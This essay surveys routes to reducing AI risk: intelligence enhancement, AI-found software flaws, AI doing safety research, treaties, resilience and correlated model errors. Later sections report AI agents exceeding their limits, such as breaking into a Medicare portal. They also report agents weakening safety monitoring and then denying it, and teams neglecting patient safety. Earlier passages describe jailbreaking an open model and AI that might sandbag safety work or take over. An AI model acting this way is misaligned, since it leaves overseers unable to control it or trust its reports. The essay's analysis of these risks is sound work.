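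He also expects abundance to weaken the motive for building superintelligence, since a world with millions of brilliant doctors and engineers would have less need for AI to cure cancer. And he thinks smarter AI researchers would more easily see the danger and stop. But many of the people building advanced AI are already very intelligent, and some of them think it could kill everyone. For them, competition seems to be a bigger obstacle to stopping than ignorance of the danger.

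### If AI arrives first

A child conceived now would be 20 in about 2047, and a commenter on *New cause area* thinks such a child would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Background risk alone is probably low enough to allow that wait, but advanced AI may arrive long before then.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement would be almost useless if superintelligence came within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that it will. He calculates that if disastrous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 13% chance that it has not arrived after 40 years and an 8% chance after 50. If enhanced people would make the world safe, having them do so in year 40 instead of year 50 would therefore reduce the total risk by about five percentage points. If the annual chance were 10%, the reduction would be about one point.

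Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is a lot, but the result depends heavily on the yearly chance. At 20% a year, the reduction would be only about 0.01 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If their chance of success were one in five, each reduction would be a fifth as large.

Benson-Tilsen has another reply that doesn't depend on guessing the date. If governments halted AI development, they would still need a plan for the years they gained, and enhancement could be that plan. This seems right, but enhancement would then supplement a halt, and the halt would have to last for decades. He also argues that so few people work on enhancement that one more could make an unusually large difference. That is a good reason to fund some research even if the odds of success are poor.

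### Intelligence without better character

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that raising intelligence without improving moral character could increase existential risk. Scientific knowledge puts powerful weapons within reach of more people, and only a few of them have to be malicious to cause great harm. Suppose 100,000 people could make a pandemic virus and one in a million would want to. Doubling the number who could would raise the expected number of attackers from 0.1 to 0.2.

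Persson and Savulescu agree with Benson-Tilsen that doing harm is easier than doing good, but draw the opposite conclusion about cognitive enhancement. Their argument is stronger where a lack of skill still prevents harm, as with engineered viruses. Benson-Tilsen's is stronger where many people can already cause the harm and nobody knows how to prevent it, which is how he sees AI. The same gain in intelligence might therefore raise one risk and lower another.

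Intelligence can make people more cooperative. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had groups play a repeated game in which two players could each gain more in any one round by cheating, but did best over many rounds by cooperating. Groups with higher test scores learned to cooperate, while cooperation in lower-scoring groups tended to break down. But even if people became more cooperative on average, one person could still release a virus. Persson and Savulescu want research into moral enhancement, for which no proven method exists. The hormone oxytocin, once a popular candidate, can make people favor their own group over outsiders.

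Benson-Tilsen sets out the case against his own view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He worries that gifted people would be drawn to AI research, especially to small, theoretical projects. Those projects need new ideas more than money or computers, so they would benefit most from extra intelligence, and regulators would find them hard to detect. Regulation depends more on time, explanation and political effort, so researchers could pull further ahead of the people trying to restrain them.

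The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that enhanced people would be even harder to align than AI. Humans already lie, seek power and change when they get it. Engineers can copy an AI system, inspect its internal workings, control what it learns and restore an earlier version, none of which is possible with a person. Millidge expects the most ambitious program of selection and editing to take 40 to 50 years. By then, ordinary people might depend on a far more capable group whose intentions they could not check.

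*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that enhanced people would still grow up in families, obey the same laws and need the same air and food as everyone else. Power would be spread among many of them, whereas one company might control millions of copies of an AI system. Change would also be slow enough for governments to respond. A commenter on the post adds that if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, the other 99% could deal with them.

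The reply is convincing for modest gains. A person with an IQ ten points higher is still within the ordinary human range, and societies have long lived with gifted people. Millidge's worry applies better to people far beyond that range, whose values nobody could predict from past experience. But Benson-Tilsen also most wants people like that to solve alignment.

### Inequality and consent

Herasight's service costs up to $50,000, not including IVF. If only wealthy parents used it, their children would gain another advantage on top of better schools and connections. Lower prices would not fully remove the inequality. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* warns that the scores predict best in populations similar to those that supplied the data, and most people in the large databases have European ancestry. In Herasight's own tests, its score kept only about 66% of its predictive strength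 in African Americans.

Commenters on *New cause area* connect the idea with eugenics, whose supporters sterilized and killed people they considered inferior. One fears that a country that adopted enhancement would look down on a neighbor that did not. Benson-Tilsen opposes any pressure on parents and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone. He expects families to use it to different degrees, producing a continuous range of people instead of two castes. But the same commenter points out that the technology's inventors will not decide how governments use it.

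Children can't consent to selection or editing, just as they can't consent to their schooling or nearly everything else their parents decide for them. Selection does not harm a particular child in the usual sense, because a different choice would have produced a different child. Editing is harder to defend, since a mistake could injure someone who would otherwise have been healthy and could pass to that person's descendants.

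Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries more about life after birth. A child chosen for intelligence may disappoint parents who paid for the selection, and other children may suffer from stigma attached to the traits parents reject. Ishii thinks governments should consider a ban, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases. Because the expected gain is only a few points, parents could easily give the score more attention than it deserves.

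### What AI can already supply

AI is improving far faster than any of these methods could improve people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people working with it resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

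Mathematical results from AI are also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, $50,000 would pay for about 5 to 50 results. Spending the same amount on embryo selection might add a few IQ points to one person, who would start work in the 2040s.

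AI is therefore already a substitute for enhanced people in solving well-defined mathematical problems. But Benson-Tilsen's definition of intelligence also covers judgment, wisdom, philosophical ability and working well with others. Nobody can check a plan for controlling a superintelligent system as reliably as a computer can check a proof. A commenter in the discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubts that mathematicians can simply be set to work on the central problems of alignment.

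In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) quotes William Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but expects that people who understood the ideas could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, though he recognizes that others may be happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

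Human judgment would be especially valuable if people couldn't trust an AI system's advice about its own safety. Enhancement might improve that judgment, and people may also need to practice it so that they don't lose the skill by relying on AI. But companies select embryos for traits that researchers can measure, and Herasight tested its genetic score on short reasoning tests and similar tasks, which are close to what AI already does cheaply. Researchers largely don't know whether the same genes improve judgment. They could start to find out now by comparing the forecasting records of adult siblings with different scores.

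## Threats that AI itself creates

The third version of the argument for needing AI holds that only AI will be fast and capable enough to deal with the dangers of AI. Relying on AI for this looks like a poor plan if people can't trust an AI system's advice about its own safety. Computer security offers the best test of the argument so far, because attackers and defenders both already use AI. A harder case is loss of control, in which people become permanently unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems.

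### Finding, fixing and installing

Most large programs contain mistakes that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a computer. To remove such a flaw, someone has to find it, write a fix (called a patch) and install the patch on every machine that runs the program. The attacker needs an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. If both times start on the day someone first discovers the flaw, a machine is in danger for

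*time until its owner installs the patch − time until attackers have an exploit*

AI has most sped up the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

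The method also works on mathematics. The same model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with one researcher supervising.

Writing the patches takes longer. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. The model flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the projects, which had patched 75. The count was low partly because most of the projects were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average,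 and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Installing a patch is often the slowest step. In 2024 the telecommunications company Verizon reported that organizations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technicians often have to test a patch first in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require shutting machines down temporarily. Most attacks use flaws that the victim could already have patched.

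### A head start of about six months

Defenders benefit from finding flaws first only until attackers have equally capable AI. Attackers can most easily get it from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

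Safety training does little to stop someone misusing these models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But Epoch AI's researchers also met no refusals when they asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, though they described the work as a security exercise.

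Six months may not be enough time to patch software, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. If a patch takes two weeks to write and half of all organizations install it within another 55 days, half of them are safe after about ten weeks, but attackers can study the patch while the rest remain exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each and within 48 hours.

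After publication, the attackers' delay shrinks from six months to about two days. An organization that takes 55 days to install the patch is in danger for 53 of them. The head start helps defenders find flaws and write patches, but gives them almost no extra time to install them.

The Firefox result has limits. The project cost more than $100,000, including preparation, and the attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no working attack. But keeping code secret may not help for long, because Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose code is not public. Real attackers are also getting faster. Digital Today reports that they used one flaw within 20 hours of its announcement and another in less than ten.

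In October 2026, several researchers using an OpenAI model discovered a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that they planned to distribute the patch before announcing the flaw, but news of it got out more than six hours early. Other serious flaws and attacks that month led people to call it "Black October." *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes network defenders facing a flood of attacks, flaws and false alarms. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) interprets the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in reported flaws to last a long time.

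The obvious remedy is to install updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but a week is still longer than GLM-5.3 needed. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organizations use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. That could save weeks, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to trust a patch that its scanner manufacturer had never tested.

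### Defenses that work without a patch

Some of the best protection doesn't depend on winning this race. In older programming languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products to such errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these errors. As Google wrote more of its new Android code in these languages, the share of Android's flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though Google did not rewrite most of the old code.

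Isolation divides a system into parts so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the others. This is why GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw in Firefox. The American defense research agency DARPA once gave professional hackers control of part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter and invited them to take over the flight controls, but they failed. The parts ran on a small program called seL4, whose developers had proved mathematically that its code did exactly what they specified. The proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years.

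As a complement to both methods, AI could make them much cheaper by translating old programs into safer languages and writing the proofs.

Offline backups help organizations recover after a cyberattack succeeds. In 2017 a Russian cyberattack called NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk used it to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. A company could get the same protection deliberately by regularly disconnecting a backup.

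The claim that only AI can defend against AI is therefore only partly true in computer security. Human reviewers can no longer match AI at finding flaws, so defenders who refuse to use it will probably fall behind attackers at that step. But this doesn't show that humanity needs to build more powerful AI, because defenders can use AI that already exists, and the steps after finding a flaw depend mostly on staff, money and how much downtime an organization can tolerate.

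### Using AI to make AI safe

The most ambitious AI-dependent strategy for preventing loss of control is to have AI systems do the safety research. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up research into still better AI. In the second, people safely use AI to improve alignment, risk evaluation, and society's ability to hold back AI development, which makes it safe to use more capable systems. The strategy requires the second loop to stay ahead of the first or slow it down.

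An invented example shows why Carlsmith thinks this matters so much. Suppose that, at human speed, it would take five years to build an AI system nobody could control and 20 years to learn how to make one safe. If AI made only the first kind of research ten times faster, the dangerous system would be six months away, and governments would need to halt development for more than 19 years to give safety research time to finish. If AI sped up both tenfold, a halt of 18 months would be enough.

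Critics object that the plan is circular. People want AI's help because they don't know how to make AI trustworthy, but if they can't trust it, they can't rely on its research. Connor Leahy and colleagues complained in 2024 that people who propose such plans assume alignment will be solved along the way, and explain how only by saying that unaligned AI will help. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for decades, have argued that people should become smarter first and then solve alignment themselves.

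Carlsmith describes three problems with using AI for safety research. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking AI system might deliberately do poor safety research while working well on everything else. Any system capable enough to help might also be capable enough to take over.

The first problem already arises when AI does mathematics. Mythos Preview took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. The researchers were not cryptography experts, but the question had a definite answer. A proposal for keeping a superintelligent system honest might have no equivalent of a proof. In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check with experiments than about purely theoretical work.

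His main reply to the charge of circularity is that the first AIs to do safety research don't have to be fully trustworthy. There may be a "sweet spot" in which systems could improve safety a great deal but couldn't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Safety would then depend on the systems' limits rather than their good intentions. If developers paused there for as long as possible, they could have AI do a huge amount of safety research before building anything stronger.

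Carlsmith acknowledges that this sweet spot may not exist. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful for safety, or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot in weeks. Useful safety skills might also arrive later than the skills for improving AI. He still thinks it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available because of the existing objections, especially since a long worldwide pause would also be hard to achieve.

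The reply shows that the plan isn't circular, but it makes the plan depend on somebody stopping at the sweet spot while competitors are tempted to continue. Carlsmith admits that people rightly distrust anyone who promises to race to the edge of danger and then stop. His plan therefore isn't evidence that AI can replace treaties and laws.

### Proposals to halt or limit AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to align it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a treaty that would put all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest barring anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient AI. If a country refused to shut down an illegal data center, the others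 would have to be willing to destroy it.

Such a treaty would have some advantages over the Biological Weapons Convention. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and large data centers use so much electricity that satellites and power records can reveal them. But the limit would become less useful as methods improved. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only eight in about nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore include research in the ban, although a few people doing research on paper would be much harder to detect than a data center.

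The treaty also depends on what governments believe. A government that thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has nothing to gain by cheating. One that puts the chance at 5% might consider cheating a good bet, because the winner could dominate its rivals. Months of organized argument barely changed forecasters' views on this risk, so it is risky to assume that every major power will come to agree. An accident that frightened them all might have more effect.

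In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. An article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* argues that the bill would make today's AI illegal. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

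A law has penalties, which a voluntary promise lacks, but courts would need definitions they could apply, and other countries would need to adopt similar rules. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within months and then take the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down, since some of them learn from American models, but lawmakers considering a ban could not count on that.

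On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. To measure ability, they favored an approach suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A better model might give it 1 in 5, for a perplexity of 5.

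Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure does not capture much of what makes a model capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

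Kaplan's criticism seems right, and it applies to more than perplexity. If an agreement limits a valuable product by any single number, companies have a reason to improve the product in ways that number doesn't measure. A workable agreement would need several tests that outsiders run and often change. Every leading developer would have to join, including those that publish their models' weights. The agreement would probably also need government approval, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Without penalties, each company would keep to the limit only while it trusted the others to do so.

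All three proposals are non-AI routes, so if any one of them works, the claim that only AI can defend against AI is false. However, none of them is in force.

### Defensive technology and resilience

Other writers want to make society harder to harm, whoever or whatever attacks it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called his version of this approach "d/acc" in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The *d* stands mainly for defense, but also for decentralization and democracy. He wants to speed up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air, secure software, local energy supplies and tools for checking information. He prefers this to a world authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology, because such an authority could become a tyranny.

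Most of Buterin's examples are non-AI routes, and they overlap with Carlsmith's precautions. Better vaccines, ultraviolet light and secure computers would make it harder for an AI system to seize power, so they could widen the sweet spot in which people can use AI for safety research. Carlsmith notes that Buterin cares about a wide range of threats, including Covid and authoritarian government, while *AI for AI safety* concentrates on alignment.

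Buterin also recognized that defense might not be ready in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new authorization each week from three international bodies. Manufacturers would have to build this mechanism into the chips years before an emergency, and all the major powers would have to trust the three bodies.

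In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on institutions than on inventions. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take AI-driven AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against the risks of AI.

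The patching problem fits their argument well. AI can find thousands of flaws in a month, but how much safer anyone becomes depends on the people who write, test and install the patches. That work is slow, which is dangerous when attackers such as criminal gangs face fewer constraints and don't have to plan around downtime.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects that no society can be resilient to its own extinction. In the formula *p = c × g × e*, preparing for a pandemic can lower the chance that it spreads everywhere (*g*) or kills everyone (*e*). If a superintelligent system had already taken control, *g* and *e* might both be close to 1 however well people had prepared, so only lowering *c*, the chance that such a system takes control, would help much.

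Krueger is right about recovery, but many resilience measures also lower *c*. An AI system seeking power would need computers to run on, money, and some way to threaten or kill people. Secure data centers and DNA screening would remove some of its options. These measures help most against systems only somewhat more capable than people. They might do nothing against a system that could invent an attack nobody had imagined. The disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore largely about whether anyone will build such a system, and resilience is a weak reason for confidence if someone might.

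### Nielsen's argument about supplying safety

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this debate pays too much attention to whether AI escapes human control. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects scientific progress to reveal one eventually, and superintelligence to reveal it much sooner. Even an obedient AI would then be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult. A recipe may not be ruinous if a defense is invented first, as Buterin hopes, but the only defense against some recipes might be never to discover them.

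Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment is the kind of safety that markets supply, because customers want AI that does what they ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers developed, made chatbots polite enough to sell and helped ChatGPT succeed. Nielsen thinks this intensified the race to superintelligence. Markets don't supply protection against recipes for ruin, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

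For example, suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would save the world $1 billion. If the company that pays for it captures only 0.5% of the benefit, it gets back $5 million and loses the other $5 million. Companies would readily spend $10 million to make a chatbot more reliable if that brought in $50 million of sales, but they would leave the safety measure to governments or charities.

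Nielsen considers alignment a useful smaller goal that people have mistaken for the main one, making the world safe. He was replying to some readers who took him to mean that people should not align AI at all. One company can align its own system, but militaries, criminals and open-weight developers will build others with different limits or none. Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which supports him on this point.

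Nielsen's claim that alignment research has made human extinction more likely is harder to assess. Companies might have raced almost as fast without that research, and an unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone before any cult could. Nielsen also admits that he can't see a complete path to success. But his argument weakens the idea that only AI can defend against AI, because a defending AI doesn't solve the problem if every advance in AI also makes a recipe for ruin easier to obtain.

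Nielsen suggests that people working on safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds strength elsewhere in society. Anthropic's program for finding software flaws has a mixed result by that test. Anthropic alone decided who would get the model, and even after its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, most of the world's organizations had no access. But each patch in widely used open-source software protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they use Anthropic's products.

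## What depending on AI costs

Dependence on AI begins when people need an AI system to keep working, for example because a hospital uses it every day to decide which patients to treat. Such a system can help prevent disasters and still lower resilience. Its users may all fail at once, people may lose the skills to take over, the system may make unexpected mistakes, and control may pass to a few suppliers or away from people altogether.

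### Many users, one failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the damage was wide because many large organizations relied on the same security product.

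Something similar may be possible with AI services. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of September 3, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its Memphis data center that also affected other companies using its computers. Some Grok services were down for three and a half hours.

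Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail at once. If each were down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year. The companies have not identified a common cause, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* raises the possibility of a hidden shared dependency. A customer who pays for a second service as a backup assumes that no such dependency exists, and usually can't check.

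### Ten checks can be worth two

An outage is obvious, but a mistake shared by many AI models can go unnoticed. Suppose AI models screen orders for synthetic DNA, and each model misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If ten models made their errors independently, all ten would miss the same dangerous order once in 10 billion times. Ten copies of one model might all miss it one time in ten. If a shared weakness lets just 1% of dangerous orders past all ten models, the combined miss rate is at least 100 million times the rate for independent errors.

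For two checks that each miss a share *p* of dangerous orders, and whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is

*p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when their errors always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which would make the figure 4.5%. The nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

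Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many independent votes, but this comparison favors people because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people.

Using many suppliers doesn't solve the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems. That is more than twice the number predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though errors in the answer key or automatic grading could account for some of these failures. Chen compares the pattern to one in the models that banks used to price bundles of loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies relied on similar models and badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together, so human institutions can also make the same mistake at once.

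Errors may not become more varied as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one test, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, which can matter more. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than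 same-family pairs.

A check that works in a completely different way adds more protection than a tenth screening model. If every model missed a dangerous airborne virus, an air filter would still trap it.

### Skills that people stop using

A manual backup is useful only if people can still do the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' own skills decline after they start using AI. In that study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, at four Polish clinics that had introduced it to highlight possible growths.

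In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies also done without AI. A large American study in 2014 linked each additional percentage point of detection to a 3% lower risk of later cancer. If that relationship is causal, a lasting six-point fall in detection would raise the risk by about a fifth.

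However, the Polish researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed between periods, or something else may have changed at the clinics.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. These are the shares of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

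| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

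The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a clinic that gave up AI permanently, but less so in a sudden outage, because doctors would have been relying on AI the day before.

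All the Norwegian doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Someone who trained with AI from the start might have no earlier skill to recover.

Institutions can lose skills even when AI is not involved. In the 2000s, the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads discovered that it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records, and nearly everyone who understood the process had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by about a year.

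### Usually right, sometimes wrong

AI systems are harder to plan around than machines that fail predictably, because they sometimes fail at tasks that look trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to about 86%.

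If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 tries in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions, some of which they got wrong every time. Asking the same model again is therefore a weak safeguard. Asking another model may not help much either, since in one set 15 of 18 models failed the same variant.

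The test was deliberately hard for AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. A person may therefore be a better second check on an AI system than another AI system, even if the person makes more mistakes.

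An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, so it can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. *Information Age* reports that one agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

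ABC News describes two more recent cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

Nineteen cases don't give a failure rate, because agents carry out an enormous number of tasks and some incidents may have gone unnoticed. The cases involving monitoring are probably the most worrying, since companies use monitoring to catch all the others.

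### Teams in which nobody is responsible

AI agents that behave well alone can behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

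The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers), all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for two less capable ones.

Team members focused on their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it also happens in human groups when everyone assumes someone else will deal with a problem.

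Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. With both measures, teams usually did about as well as a single agent.

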